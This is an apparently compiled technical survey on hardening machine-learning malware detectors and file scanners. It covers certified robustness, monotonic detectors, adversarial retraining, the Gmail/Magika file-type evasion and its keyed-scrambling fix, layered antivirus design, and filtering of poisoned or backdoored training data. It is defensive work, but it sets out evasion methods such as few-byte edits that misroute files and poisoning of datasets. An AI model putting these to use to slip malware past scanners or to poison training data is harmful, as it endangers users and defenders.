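Randomised smoothing replaces a classifier's single answer with a vote over many noisy copies of the input. It needs no knowledge of the classifier's internals, so it works on networks of any size. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved the formula that later work generally uses. The builder first trains the base classifier on noisy inputs, because an ordinary classifier copes badly with them. Certifying one input then takes four steps:

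1. Make about 100 copies of the input, add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every number in each copy, and note which class the base classifier picks most often.
2. Make a much larger fresh set of noisy copies, 100,000 in the original experiments, and count how many fall in that class.
3. Use the count to compute p, a lower bound on the probability that a noisy copy falls in that class. The bound may be too high with probability at most α, usually 0.001.
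4. If p is no more than one half, abstain. Otherwise return the class, with the certified radius

R = σΦ⁻¹(p).

Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share p of the area to its left. The radius is an ℓ₂ distance.

The proof uses the worst case among all classifiers that put a share p of the original noisy copies in the winning class. If the attacker shifts the input by a distance d, the classifier that helps the attacker most has a flat boundary at right angles to the shift. It still puts a share Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ) of the shifted copies in the winning class. Any other classifier with the same p puts at least that share there, so the winning class keeps its majority as long as d is less than σΦ⁻¹(p).

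With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, Φ⁻¹(p) is 1.28 and R is about 0.64. The value of p has to be the lower bound, not the observed share. If 900 of 1,000 copies agree, the observed share is 0.9 but the lower bound is only about 0.87, which reduces R to about 0.56.

The number of copies also caps the radius. If all 1,000 copies agree, the true probability could still be slightly below 1. The lowest value that would produce a unanimous vote with probability 0.001 is 0.001^(1/1000), or about 0.993, which gives an R of about 1.23, the largest possible with 1,000 copies at this noise level. The cap rises to 1.60 with 10,000 copies and to 1.91 with 100,000.

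These distances are small. Changing all 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 picture by 8/255, the standard ℓ∞ budget, is an ℓ₂ change of 1.74. Even a unanimous vote of 1,000 copies at σ = 0.5 doesn't guarantee that the decision will survive a change that large.

### What smoothing costs

On one graphics card, Cohen and colleagues needed 15 seconds to certify a CIFAR-10 picture and 110 seconds for a larger ImageNet photograph. Predicting an ImageNet label without a radius took only 0.15 seconds with 100 noisy copies, but the classifier abstained on 12% of pictures. With 10,000 copies, it abstained on 1%. An attacker can also cause abstentions by moving an input to where the vote is nearly even, so a scanner built this way needs a rule for them. Blocking those files raises more false alarms, but letting them through helps attackers, because causing an abstention is easier than changing the decision.

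Smoothing also reduces accuracy, because noise strong enough to hide an attacker's change hides real detail too. At σ = 0.25, the ImageNet classifier had 67% clean accuracy and 49% certified accuracy at radius 0.5. At σ = 1.0, it could certify 12% of pictures at the larger radius of 3.0, but clean accuracy fell to 44%.

*Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) still describes computing time as the method's main weakness. Researchers have mostly responded by using fewer copies. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026), for example, uses 10,000 copies of each CIFAR-10 picture.

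Accuracy has improved more. In 2022 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues put a diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise from images, in front of an ordinary classifier, so that the classifier no longer had to learn from noisy pictures. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, found that the cleaned pictures differ more from the originals as σ rises. They raised certified accuracy by training the classifier on the noise that the diffusion model handles worst. This doesn't improve speed, because the denoiser still has to run on every copy.

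### Computing bounds through the network

Bound propagation, which needs no random samples, replaces each input number with the range of values an attacker could give it, then works out the range of every unit in the network, layer by layer. For example, if a unit computes 2a − b, where a lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and b between 0.1 and 0.3, its output must lie between 0.5 and 1.1. The method certifies the input if the correct class's score at the last layer must exceed every other class's score.

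The ranges tend to grow too wide because simple interval arithmetic does not account for units depending on the same inputs. If two units both equal a, their difference is always zero, but the method gives it a range from −0.2 to 0.2. Over many layers, this extra width can make the result useless. Builders therefore train the network to keep its ranges narrow, which restricts what it can learn. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, add that the time and memory required make the approach impractical for complex networks.

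A related method limits how fast the network's output can change. If a two-class score f(x) can change by at most K per unit of ℓ₂ distance, where K is the network's Lipschitz constant, no input change smaller than |f(x)|/K can flip the score's sign. Multiplying the constants of the separate layers gives an upper bound on K, but usually one that is far too large. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) avoids this by building the network from operations that never increase distances, such as rotations, so that K is at most 1. A certificate then takes a single run of the network and has no sampling error.

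### The best certified results

The table lists strong results from 2026. AD-CERT, from *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026), uses bound propagation. HyCAS, from *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (2026), uses smoothing noise.

| Method | Images | Largest change covered | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
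|---|---|---|---|---|
| LipNeXt | CIFAR-10 | ℓ₂, 36/255 (0.14) | 92.7% | 81.7% |
| LipNeXt | CIFAR-10 | ℓ₂, 108/255 (0.42) | 92.7% | 55.8% |
| HyCAS | CIFAR-10 | ℓ₂, 0.75 | up to 85.4% | 44.3% |
| AD-CERT | CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 2/255 | 79.21% | 65.08% |
| AD-CERT | CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 53.69% | 35.84% |
| LipNeXt | ImageNet | ℓ₂, 36/255 (0.14) | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| LipNeXt | ImageNet | ℓ₂, 1.0 | 41.0% | 22.4% |
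| HyCAS | ImageNet | ℓ₂, 1.5 | up to 72.3% | 32.7% |

At the standard budget of 8/255, an older design called SortNet beats AD-CERT and reaches 40.39% certified accuracy and 54.84% clean accuracy. The best adversarially trained model has 73.71% robust accuracy at that budget and 93.68% clean accuracy. A buyer who requires proof at 8/255 therefore loses nearly 40 points of accuracy on unaltered images.

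On ImageNet at radius 1.0, LipNeXt's certified accuracy is 22.4%, well below the 37% that Cohen and colleagues achieved by smoothing in 2019. But LipNeXt needs only one run to produce a certificate, while smoothing needs thousands. *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (2026) finds that smoothing with diffusion models still leads on ImageNet, although its own method runs 9 to 12 times faster.

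The HyCAS results at larger radii need checking. They include 5.42% certified accuracy on ImageNet at radius 2.0 with σ = 0.25. Under the standard formula, certifying a radius of eight times σ would require about ten million billion noisy copies of each picture, so the figure must rest on a different proof or be wrong. Anyone shown a certified radius should ask for σ, the number of copies and α, and use the formula to check whether that many copies could certify that radius.

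### Proofs about the wrong change

Cullen and colleagues argue that certificates may create a false sense of security. A certificate guarantees that all inputs within a certain radius get the same answer, but that answer may be wrong. A classifier that calls every file harmless would get a certificate for every file. A malicious file that an attacker has already altered can also get a certified verdict of "harmless". The researchers also warn that an attacker who sees the radii learns where not to search, so a product shouldn't reveal them.

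Certified accuracy partly addresses this objection because it counts only test inputs that the model classifies correctly. If a scanner detects a malicious file and the certificate covers the attacker's changes, it will still detect the altered versions. But on a customer's machine, nobody knows in advance whether a file is malicious, so a certificate is no evidence that the file is safe.

The choice of distance is a more serious problem for security products. An ℓ₂ certificate doesn't usefully cover a rotated picture, and malware authors have no reason to keep their changes small. Researchers have adapted smoothing to files by randomly deleting or masking bytes, or by voting over separate chunks. *EXE-Bench* (Ponte, Gibert and colleagues, 2026) compared 30 Windows malware detectors, including many that use these methods, under attacks that could insert megabytes of content from harmless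 programs. On a robustness scale from 0 to 1, a plain network called BBDnn scored 0.79. Its versions with random deletion and masking scored 0.61 and 0.62, and its chunk-based versions did worse. This is probably because many of the votes came from pieces of harmless programs.

The comparison favored the certifiable detectors by testing them only with attacks prepared on other models, because attacking them directly took too much computing. The detectors that delete or mask bytes at random ranked lowest overall, largely because they are slow, while some of the chunk-based detectors were the fastest. BBDnn with random deletion kept its performance on unattacked files, and it rose from 22nd to fourth place when Ponte and colleagues left speed out of the ranking. But its speed score implies that it took about three seconds per file using only 100 copies, compared with about 0.02 seconds for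 the plain network. Certifying a file would require about 4,000 copies.

Smoothing a file's measurements takes less computation than smoothing its bytes. In *Towards Certified Malware Detection*, Giri, Nicolazzo and colleagues (2026) sort 2,381 measurements into groups, blank out a fifth of the groups at random, add noise to some of the rest, and take 50 votes. At an allowed error of 0.001, 50 unanimous votes support a lower bound of only about 0.87 on the probability of the winning label. The resulting radius applies to changes in the measurements, so someone still has to work out which edits to a real file stay within it.

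### Monotonic detectors

The best reply to the objection about distance is to prove that a detected file stays detected no matter how much content an attacker adds. This holds if the detector is monotonic, meaning that raising any of its measurements can never lower its malware score, and if adding content to a file can only raise those measurements.

One way to build such a detector is to forbid negative weights. Suppose an ordinary detector gives a program 2 points for encrypting many files, 1 point for hiding its code and −1.5 points for containing text from a well-known program, and raises an alarm at 2 points. Ransomware that does the first two things scores 3, but adding the text cuts its score to 1.5, so the ransomware gets through. Without the negative weight, adding the text could not lower the score. *Mal2GCN* (2021) explains that this also works in a neural network because, if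 no weight in any layer is negative, raising a layer's inputs can never lower its outputs, and the same is then true of the whole network.

In *Adversarially Robust Malware Detection Using Monotonic Classification*, Incer, Theodorides and colleagues (2018) chose features for this approach by checking whether an attacker could easily switch each one on or off, and dropped those that an attacker could easily switch both ways. Removing a digital signature is easy but getting one from a trusted company is hard, so they recorded the absence of each trusted signature as a suspicious feature. They merged two ways of loading the same library into one feature, because an attacker could swap one for the other.

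At a false-positive rate of about 1%, Incer and colleagues' monotonic detector caught 61.9% of malware on average, while an ordinary detector using all the measurements caught 74.6%. The monotonic detector can't use evidence that a file is harmless, which explains at least some of the loss. They recovered most of it by running both detectors together, with stricter thresholds, and flagging a file if either one did. The pair caught 73% of malware at about the same false-positive rate. The monotonic detector caught 56% of malware in this setup, and an attacker could not hide those files with the easy changes on the list, but might still hide the other 17%.

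Microsoft has run monotonic models alongside ordinary ones in its Defender antivirus since late 2018. It says they catch less malware overall than the ordinary models, but that one of them blocked malware on about 200,000 devices a month that no other model stopped. The monotonic models ignore digital signatures because criminals had obtained valid ones by posing as real businesses. The ransomware LockerGoga carried such a signature.

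### Detectors that are robust by design

In *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design*, Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz (2025) turn this idea into a general theory. They start from a list of the changes an attacker can make to a program. If none of those changes can lower any measurement, and the classifier is monotonic, then no sequence of them can turn a "malicious" verdict into a "harmless" one. They also prove the converse, that any robust detector can be rewritten as a monotonic one by processing its measurements suitably. Requiring monotonicity therefore doesn't rule out any robust detector in principle, but the proof does not provide a practical way to find good measurements.

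They chose 40 measurements by hand, including the number of sections in a file and the number of functions it imports. Proportions don't qualify because adding content to a file can lower them. If a suspicious byte value makes up 10% of a file, doubling the file's size with other bytes cuts its share to 5%. The EMBER measurements, an older version of those in the EMBER2024 scanner, include many proportions.

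The team ran eight attacks on 200 malicious files that each detector had caught. In the table, AUC is the probability that the detector scores a random malicious file above a random harmless one, so guessing gives 50%. "Withstood" is the share of files that the detector still caught under all eight attacks.

| Detector | AUC, 40 chosen measurements | Withstood | AUC, EMBER measurements | Withstood |
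|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary neural network | 89.9% | 100% | 91.6% | 82.0% |
| Monotonic neural network | 69.0% | 100% | 87.4% | 71.5% |
| Ordinary decision trees | 92.3% | 99.0% | 97.5% | 75.0% |
| Monotonic decision trees | 76.2% | 100% | 92.7% | 73.5% |

With the chosen measurements, no attack got past the monotonic detectors, as the proof requires, but they were too inaccurate to use alone. With the EMBER measurements, the guarantee fails and monotonicity didn't help. Most of the protection in this test came from the choice of measurements, since the ordinary network using the same 40 measurements also withstood every attack. Monotonicity adds assurance against untested combinations of the listed changes, but lowers AUC by 16 to 21 points.

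To recover accuracy, Gimenez and colleagues built ERDALT, which learns from example attacks how to combine measurements so that those attacks cannot lower the combined values. For instance, if an attacker can replace one Windows function with an equivalent, the system can count both together. ERDALT reached 93.0% AUC on the EMBER measurements and withstood 96.0% of the test. Its robustness isn't certified, because the examples may not include every change an attacker can make.

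Even a fully monotonic model can fail if the surrounding software breaks the assumption that adding content never lowers the score. In *Non-Negative Networks Against Adversarial Attacks* (2018), 0.6% of malicious files evaded a network that should in theory have allowed none. The network read a fixed length of data and filled unused space with padding, which it had learned to score as slightly malicious. Adding content to a file displaced some padding and so lowered the score.

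Monotonicity also protects in only one direction, so an attacker can still get a harmless file blocked by adding suspicious content until the detector flags it. The proof doesn't help with malware that the detector never caught, and a certified detector needs retraining as much as any other. One of Incer and colleagues' monotonic models caught 57% of malware just after its training data ended in March 2013, but only 44% in a test set from June 2014, and its false-positive rate rose from 1.0% to 4.6%.

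## Hardening malware detectors and file scanners

Adversarial training for images assumes that an attacker can change each pixel value slightly and independently. A malware author can make changes of any size as long as the program still works, but can rarely change one feature the detector measures without changing others.

### Editing measurements and editing files

A feature-space attack changes the numbers that a detector computes from a file, while a problem-space attack changes the file itself. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019) sets out the difference formally. The difference matters a great deal for scanners like the EMBER2024 one, though hardly at all for photographs, where the numbers are the picture. The EMBER2024 scanner measures how often each of the 256 possible byte values occurs in a file. As shares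 of the file, these frequencies must add up to 1, so a feature-space attack that raises all 256 a little produces numbers that no real file could have.

The attacker may not know how to build a suitable file even when one could exist. Adding one function call to a program also means adding the call's parameters and the code it depends on, which changes other measurements. Pierazzi and colleagues call these side-effect features. They can raise or lower the detector's score, and the attacker usually can't predict which.

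Anyone designing a realistic attack has to specify which edits are available, what behaviour must survive them, whether the result would look plausible to an analyst, and whether the edits would survive automatic clean-up. Clean-up is an easy defence, because attackers gain nothing by adding unused permissions or unreachable code that the scanner ignores.

An attacker doesn't have to keep changes to malware small. Pierazzi and colleagues copied pieces of harmless Android apps into malicious ones, which took a few minutes per app, and evaded both a well-known detector and a hardened version of it. The hardened version spreads its weights more evenly across features, so an attacker must change more of them, but this gives little protection if changes are easy to make. In *REPLICANT*, McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues (2026) got 99.1% of malware past the ordinary version and 98.2% past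 the hardened one, using at most 20 queries per app and practising on a surrogate model of the same design.

Such figures assume that the altered apps still work. *DroidBreaker* (2026) points out that earlier Android attacks were often not fully tested for this. A defender who counts broken apps as successful attacks will overestimate the danger, and may train a detector on files that no attacker would send.

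### Which changes to train against

Pierazzi and colleagues proved that a file-level attack can succeed only if a feature-space attack can succeed under matching constraints. A detector that withstands every permitted change to its measurements therefore withstands every real edit too, provided the permitted changes include everything that real edits can produce. This seems to favour training on altered measurements, which takes much less work because nobody has to build working programs. However, such a wide set of changes will also produce measurements for many impossible files, and learning to resist those may reduce accuracy for no benefit.

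*On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks* (2022) tested whether training on unrealistic adversarial examples, which take less computation to generate, protects models against realistic attacks. In tests on text, botnet traffic and malware, it worked only under specific conditions. *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (Li, Akil and Bertino, 2026) describes a case where it failed.

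Li and colleagues' detector converts a Windows program into an image and classifies it with an image network. They built it to cope with drift, the gradual change in malware that makes old training data less useful. Each month, the detector retrains on a fixed collection from March to May 2024 plus 500 labelled files from the current month, and learns to represent old and new files in similar ways. They tested it on the following month's malware, for five months. In each month of their data, 27% to 50% of the malware families had not appeared the month before.

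The comparison covered five defences. Three use projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard method for finding changes that make a model misclassify images. All three use it to alter new files during training, but they differ in how they treat older files: one leaves them unaltered, one alters them to raise the model's loss, and one alters them to shift its class probabilities. The other two defences use MalGuise, an attack that rearranges a program's internal calls without changing what the program does. One applies it only to new malware, and the other applies it to both new and old malware.

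Attack success is the share of detected malware that escapes detection after alteration, but each model detects different malware to begin with. A model that catches only the most blatant files could look robust because those files are hard to disguise. To compare the models fairly, the team attacked only the malware that all nine trained models had detected before alteration. This left 54 to 541 files, depending on the month and the false-positive rate. The nine models included an undefended one and two versions of each PGD defence, trained at different strengths.

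The table gives averages over the five months and over false-positive rates of 0.5%, 1% and 2%. The PGD defences are the versions trained at ε = 8/255, and the PGD attack has the same budget.

| Attack used in training | Older files in training | PGD success | MalGuise success | Malware caught without an attack | Hours per monthly update |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Unaltered | 100% | 12.9% | 70.3% | 0.24 |
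| PGD | Unaltered | 79.5% | 14.1% | 58.8% | 0.71 |
| PGD | Altered to raise the loss | 12.1% | 10.2% | 57.5% | 0.90 |
| PGD | Altered to shift class probabilities | 15.6% | 14.8% | 60.1% | 1.08 |
| MalGuise | Unaltered | 100% | 5.1% | 70.0% | 0.76 |
| MalGuise | Altered | 100% | 3.2% | 31.3% | 18.40 |

Training against PGD gave no consistent protection against MalGuise, or vice versa. PGD changes every pixel slightly, while MalGuise changes only a few regions of the image, so training on one exposes the detector to few of the changes the other makes. The PGD column matters less in practice because a real attacker would have to turn the altered image back into a working program.

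The best choice for this detector is to train it on altered copies of only the new malware. That cut MalGuise's success by more than half with almost no loss of detection, and an update still took less than an hour. Altering the old malware too reduced it slightly more, but the detector then missed more than two-thirds of unaltered malware.

The absolute figures are less certain than the comparison. Malware that all nine models catch is probably harder to disguise than most, and the results varied a lot from month to month. The undefended detector also resisted MalGuise well, but the same attack succeeded more than 90% of the time against a network that reads raw bytes.

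### Varied attacks and new tools

A defender who trains a detector on real edits must still choose which edits to use. McFadden and colleagues hardened seven Android detectors in 15 rounds. In each round, they trained a new attacking program by trial and error against the current detector, saved every altered app that got through at any point, and added those apps to the detector's training data. For comparison, they hardened the same detectors with a greedy attack that always adds whichever piece of harmless code lowers the detector's score most.

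Detectors hardened with the varied attacks held up much better than those hardened with the greedy attack. On average, the trial-and-error attack succeeded 9.9% of the time against the first group and 62.4% against the second, while the greedy attack succeeded 16.3% and 35.6% of the time. A greedy attack keeps choosing the same few edits, so the detector learns to resist those and little else. However, one detector hardened with the varied attacks still let through 51.2% of the greedy attack's files.

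Hardening modestly lowered the average F1 score in the first month of testing, from 80.4 to 74.8 out of 100. F1 combines the share of malware caught with the share of alarms that are real.

In a further experiment, McFadden and colleagues hardened detectors using only half of the available code fragments. An attacker with the same half succeeded 8.7% of the time, but an attacker with the full set succeeded 91.3% of the time. *Phantomware* (2026) notes that the working variants of a malicious program form a discrete, tightly constrained set, so a detector could in principle catch every one of them. In practice the defender never has the complete list. Monotonic detectors avoid this problem for added content, but they are less accurate, as already described.

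### Updating a detector without losing its robustness

Most security products update their detectors often, and an update can undo earlier hardening. McFadden and colleagues followed their detectors for three years. Ordinary updates used 400 newly labelled apps a month, chosen because the detector was unsure about them. Robust updates also included versions of that month's malware altered to evade detection. The attacker had full access to the original detector.

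| Detector | F1 over three years | Attack success over three years |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, never updated | 26.7 | 99.9% |
| Ordinary, ordinary updates | 49.8 | 98.2% |
| Hardened, never updated | 29.5 | 0.1% |
| Hardened, ordinary updates | 47.9 | 19.4% |
| Hardened, robust updates | 49.0 | 0.6% |

Hardening did little to help the detectors keep up with new malware, and ordinary updates steadily weakened the hardening. Robust updates avoided most of that loss and lowered F1 by less than one point. However, the lowest attack success rates are too optimistic to rely on, because the team trained the attacking program once at the start and never adapted it to the updates. A fresh attacker trained against a newly hardened detector succeeded 9.9% of the time. An F1 score of 49 is also poor, so much of the malware in this test would have gone undetected without any modification.

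### How a file-type model weakened Gmail's scanners

Even a strong detector can't catch a malicious file that never reaches it. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, by Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues, describes this problem in Gmail.

Gmail doesn't have the resources to run its most thorough scanners on every attachment. It first compares each attachment with signatures of known malware. If nothing matches, it sends the file to a scanner that specialises in that type of file, such as one for PDFs. A neural network called Magika helps identify the type by reading a total of 1,536 bytes from the beginning, middle and end of the file and estimating the probability of each type. Google reported that Magika identified files 12% better than Google's earlier rules, and that specialised document scanners could check 11% more files as a result.

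Magika identifies file types, not malware, and its developers never claimed that it could resist attack. But if it mistakes a PDF for something else, the file goes to a scanner that is poor at detecting malicious PDFs. An attacker therefore only has to fool the small network in front of the scanner, which is much easier than fooling the scanner itself.

Google had also published Magika with the same parameters as the version in Gmail, so anyone could study the production model in full. The team looked for bytes that a file's format allows to vary, such as those in comments, and used the model's gradients to choose new values for them. Changing 13 bytes was enough to mislead Magika on 90% of files across seven common formats, including PDF, Word and ZIP, and every file still opened as before.

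That figure measures how often Magika erred, not how often malware got through Gmail. Gmail also looks at file names. It refused a file ending in .exe, and it appeared to send a file ending in .pdf to the PDF scanner regardless of Magika's result. With Gmail's permission, the team ran a full test using a malicious PDF that popular antivirus products had missed. They removed its extension and altered it so that both Magika and older file-type tools would misidentify it. Gmail delivered it to a second account that the team controlled. The file opened normally on Ubuntu, a version of Linux, but on some other systems the recipient would have had to restore the extension first. The test showed that malware could get through Gmail this way, but one delivered file is not enough to estimate how often an attacker could have done it.

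### Gmail's defence

The team first tried simpler remedies, judging each against an attacker who knows the method and can train surrogate models:

- **Retraining the private model.** With new random starting values, the production model no longer matched the public one, and changing 10 bytes fooled it only 35% of the time. Attackers who prepared their changes on several surrogates at once recovered most of the lost ground.
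- **Changing the network's design.** This also helped against a single surrogate and less against a varied group of them.
- **Reading bytes from secret positions.** An attacker with thousands of surrogates, each reading from different positions, still succeeded more than 90% of the time. Sending test files to the real system to narrow down the positions made this cheaper.
- **Adversarial training.** Training against 10-byte changes cut clean accuracy from 99% to 97%, and training against 15-byte changes cut it below 90%. In either case, attacks that changed more bytes than the training had covered succeeded almost every time.
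- **Making the public model misleading.** The team adjusted the public model so that its gradients pointed in different directions from the private model's. Attackers could make the same adjustment to their surrogates.

The remedy that worked scrambles the input with a secret key. It uses a single round of AES, a standard encryption method that normally repeats its round of substitution and mixing many times. The defence splits the 1,536 bytes into 96 blocks of 16, applies the round to each block, and gives the result to a model trained on files scrambled with the same key. An attacker can know everything about the defence except the key and the model's parameters. Surrogate models that the attacker trains with other keys learn different patterns, so changes that fool them rarely fool the real model.

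Using one round is a compromise between thorough scrambling and accuracy. In standard AES, a change to one byte spreads to four bytes of its block after one round and to all sixteen after two. Files of the same type tend to have similar blocks, and enough of that similarity remains after one round for the model to learn from. More rounds reduced accuracy sharply. Making each block depend on the ones before it also reduced accuracy sharply, because an early difference then alters everything that follows. Scrambling adds less than a microsecond per file.

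The team tested the defence against an attacker who had trained 512 surrogates with different keys. Attacks that changed 50 bytes now succeeded only 20% of the time. Google has since added the defence to Gmail.

This is a large improvement, but the number of bytes is only a rough guide to an attacker's effort. Most common formats let an attacker freely choose more than 1,000 bytes near the start of a file, and changing very many bytes can fool the defended model even when the changes are random. The defence's main benefit is that having the public model no longer helps an attacker. It doesn't stop someone who obtains the key, and an attacker who can query the real system repeatedly does better than one who relies on surrogates.

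The scrambling defense may also not work for other products. Nasr and colleagues suspect that it succeeds because file types differ so clearly that a model can still tell them apart after scrambling. A malware detector relies on subtler evidence, which scrambling might destroy.

### Secrecy and open release

The Gmail case offers evidence for both sides of the argument over openness. Publishing the production model gave attackers complete knowledge of it, and just replacing it with a retrained private copy made a simple attack much harder. A company that publishes the exact model it relies on for security helps attackers for no good reason.

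The case against relying on secrecy is that secrets leak and attackers can often guess them. Pierazzi and colleagues appeal to Kerckhoffs' principle, a rule from cryptography that a system should stay secure even if everything about it except the key is public. Keeping the byte positions secret failed because there were too few plausible choices. An AES key, by contrast, has at least 2¹²⁸ possible values, and the defender can publish the rest of the design for others to test.

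Open release also has benefits outside the company. *Magika* (2024) reported an average F1 score of 99% across more than a hundred file types, better than any existing tool, and VirusTotal also uses the tool. According to Google's *Announcing Magika 1.0* (2025), people download it more than a million times a month. Nasr and colleagues say that openness also lets researchers study a real system and improve its defences. Their work is weak evidence for that, because most of the team worked at Google and might have found the flaw even if Magika had not been released.

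The best arrangement for an online service is probably Gmail's current one, in which the design is public, everyone else can use a public model, and Gmail uses a private model with a secret key. This doesn't work the same way for a scanner installed on customers' machines, because every machine would have the key. An online service still has to plan for a leak. Changing the key requires training a new model, so it is worth having one ready.

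### What layers add and what they cost

Commercial antivirus products usually run cheap checks first and expensive ones later, but vendors keep the details secret. Ponte, Demetrio and colleagues (2026), in *Windows Malware Detector as a Compound AI System*, built an open imitation called OBELISK to measure what this achieves. It has three layers:

1. **Signatures.** A list of 236 byte patterns blocks known malware, and a list of known Windows files lets harmless ones through. This takes hundredths of a second.
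2. **A static model.** Decision trees judge the file from measurements like the EMBER scanner's, without running it. This takes a fraction of a second.
3. **A dynamic model.** An emulator runs the program in a simulated version of Windows, and a neural network judges its behaviour. Emulation takes about 8.1 seconds per file.

In the standard version, the static model can block a file but can't clear one. Nearly every harmless file therefore goes through the emulator, and the average file takes at least four seconds. The faster versions let the static model clear files as well. It estimates the probability p that a file is malicious and uses a small number δ to set two thresholds:

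- if p ≤ δ, the file passes;
- if p ≥ 1 − δ, the system blocks it;
- otherwise the file goes to the emulator.

With δ at about 0.037, the static model clears files it scores as at most 3.7% likely to be malicious and blocks those it scores as at least 96.3% likely. The fastest version to train used this setting and trained its later layers only on files that the earlier layers couldn't classify confidently. It caught about 96% of malware at a false-positive rate of about 1%, and took roughly a tenth as long per file as the standard version.

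The saving reduced robustness. An attacker who got a file's score below 3.7% evaded the whole system, because the file was never run in the emulator. This version's dynamic model was also trained on only 3,373 behaviour reports, compared with 67,611 for the standard version, and it stopped almost none of the attacks that reached it. The standard version was the most robust against nearly every kind of attacker. A company that can manage the full training but not the delay could set δ to about 0.003 and train the static and dynamic models on all the data. This setup kept most of the robustness and was still fast.

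Signatures were the most useful layer against attackers who didn't know them. In the standard version, they stopped about 75% of attacks when they were secret and about 25% when they were known. Many of the attacks worked by adding content from harmless programs, and some of that content matched a signature. An attacker who knows the signatures can choose other content. The 75% figure may also be too high because the team collected its signatures in 2025 and tested them on malware from 2022.

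Even failed attacks slow a layered system down, because the altered files are larger and more of them need emulation. Ponte and colleagues plan to study whether attackers could use this slowdown to overload the emulator. Their robustness figures are probably too high, because they attacked only the first two layers and did not separately test packing, a common way of compressing or encrypting a program to hide its contents.

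### A working order for hardening a scanner

1. **List every learned component.** Include the ones that never give a verdict, such as file-type models, rankers and filters that decide which files to skip. A review limited to Gmail's malware scanners would have missed Magika.

2. **Find the weakest route.** For each component, work out where a malicious file would go if that component made a mistake, and whether anything later would catch it. Do the same for technical failures. Some programs crash the emulator, and the system still has to block them or let them through. OBELISK's tests left such files out, but a working product can't.

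3. **Harden or duplicate the weak component.** Duplication is often easier. Gmail's file-name rule already worked as a second router for files that kept their extensions. Where two routers disagree about a file's type, the system can send it to both scanners, so that an attacker has to fool both routers. This costs extra scanning only when they disagree.

4. **Send uncertain files to the costlier scanner, and work out how many there will be.** Nti (2026), in *EGAMA-RC*, accepts a model's verdict automatically only if the model is confident and several other models mostly agree with it. The system settled 93.12% of files this way, and 0.136% of those verdicts were wrong. At a million files a day, the remaining 6.88% would be 68,800 files. At 8.1 seconds each, they would keep between six and seven emulators busy around the clock, and they would be far too many for analysts to read. Real traffic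 may produce more, because malware was very easy to recognise in two of Nti's three datasets. Nti also only labelled files for escalation and didn't test whether a stronger scanner would have judged them correctly.

5. **Retrain against edits that keep the program working.** Start with the current month's malware, use several different attacks, and add new kinds of edit as they appear in real samples. Run the altered programs to check that they still do what the originals did. After every update, ordinary or robust, train a fresh attack against the new detector before releasing it, because an old attack may fail for reasons that wouldn't stop a new one.

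## Protecting training data from poisoning

A detector that retrains every month takes in new data each time, some of it from people the vendor cannot vet. *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) sorts defences against poisoning by when they act. Before training, a builder can remove suspicious records. During training, they can limit how much any record affects the model. Afterwards, they can look for a backdoor and try to remove it. This last step usually requires full access to the model and a small set of clean data, so a customer who buys a finished detector can seldom do it.

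### Knowing where the data came from

Attackers can influence all three sources an anti-malware vendor typically trains on: files and reports sent back by customers' machines (telemetry), malware feeds shared across the industry, and labels taken from other scanners.

| Input | How an attacker can influence it | Useful check | What the check misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer telemetry | Become a customer and let the product report chosen files | Cap the number of files any one account can contribute | An attacker with many accounts |
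| Shared malware feeds | Upload many variants of one file | Group near-copies and count each group once | Variants that look unrelated |
| Labels from other scanners | Supply files that those scanners misjudge | Require several unrelated scanners to agree, and scan again later | Mistakes the scanners share |

The most useful preparation is a provenance record, which lists where each file came from, when it arrived, who labelled it and which versions of the model trained on it. The record doesn't stop an attack, but a vendor who learns that an account was hostile can use it to find every file the account supplied and every model trained on those files. Without a record, the vendor may have to throw away months of data.

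Signing a dataset helps protect it from tampering after collection. The publisher computes a cryptographic hash of each file, a short fingerprint that changes if anything in the file changes, and signs the list of hashes. This matters most when a dataset is only a list of web links, because anyone who buys an expired domain controls what its links return. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) cites an estimate that an attacker could poison 0.01% of LAION-400M, a collection of about 400 million captioned images, for about $60. Anyone who checked the hashes on download would notice the swapped images. A signature proves only that a file hasn't changed since signing, so it doesn't help if the file was already poisoned.

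Deduplication limits how much an attacker gains by repetition. Removing exact copies does little, because changing one byte makes a file that no longer matches, so the vendor has to group files that share most of their contents. This would have reduced the effect of the many near-identical ransomware files on VirusTotal. Deduplicating these groups also discards some real variety, since common malware families have many variants.

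To check labels, a vendor can train a model on part of the data and have an analyst review the remaining files for which the model confidently predicts a different label. The vendor can also hold new files back until a second scan, as Joyce and colleagues did with harmless files for EMBER2024. But holding files back delays training on new malware families, which appear every month.

### Filtering outliers with spectral signatures

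Some poisoned records pass every check on their source and label. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, proposed finding them by the traces they leave in a trained network:

1. Train a network on all the data, including any poison.
2. For each class, record every example's representation, meaning the numbers that one of the network's later layers computes for it.
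3. Subtract the class average and find the direction in which the representations vary most. A standard calculation, singular value decomposition, does this.
4. Score each example by the square of its distance from the average along that direction.
5. Remove the highest-scoring examples. The number to remove is 1.5 times the largest number of poisoned examples the builder expects.
6. Train a new network from scratch on the rest.

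The method works because a trigger very strongly predicts the attacker's chosen class, so the network learns to amplify the trigger's signal. The same calculation failed on the raw images.

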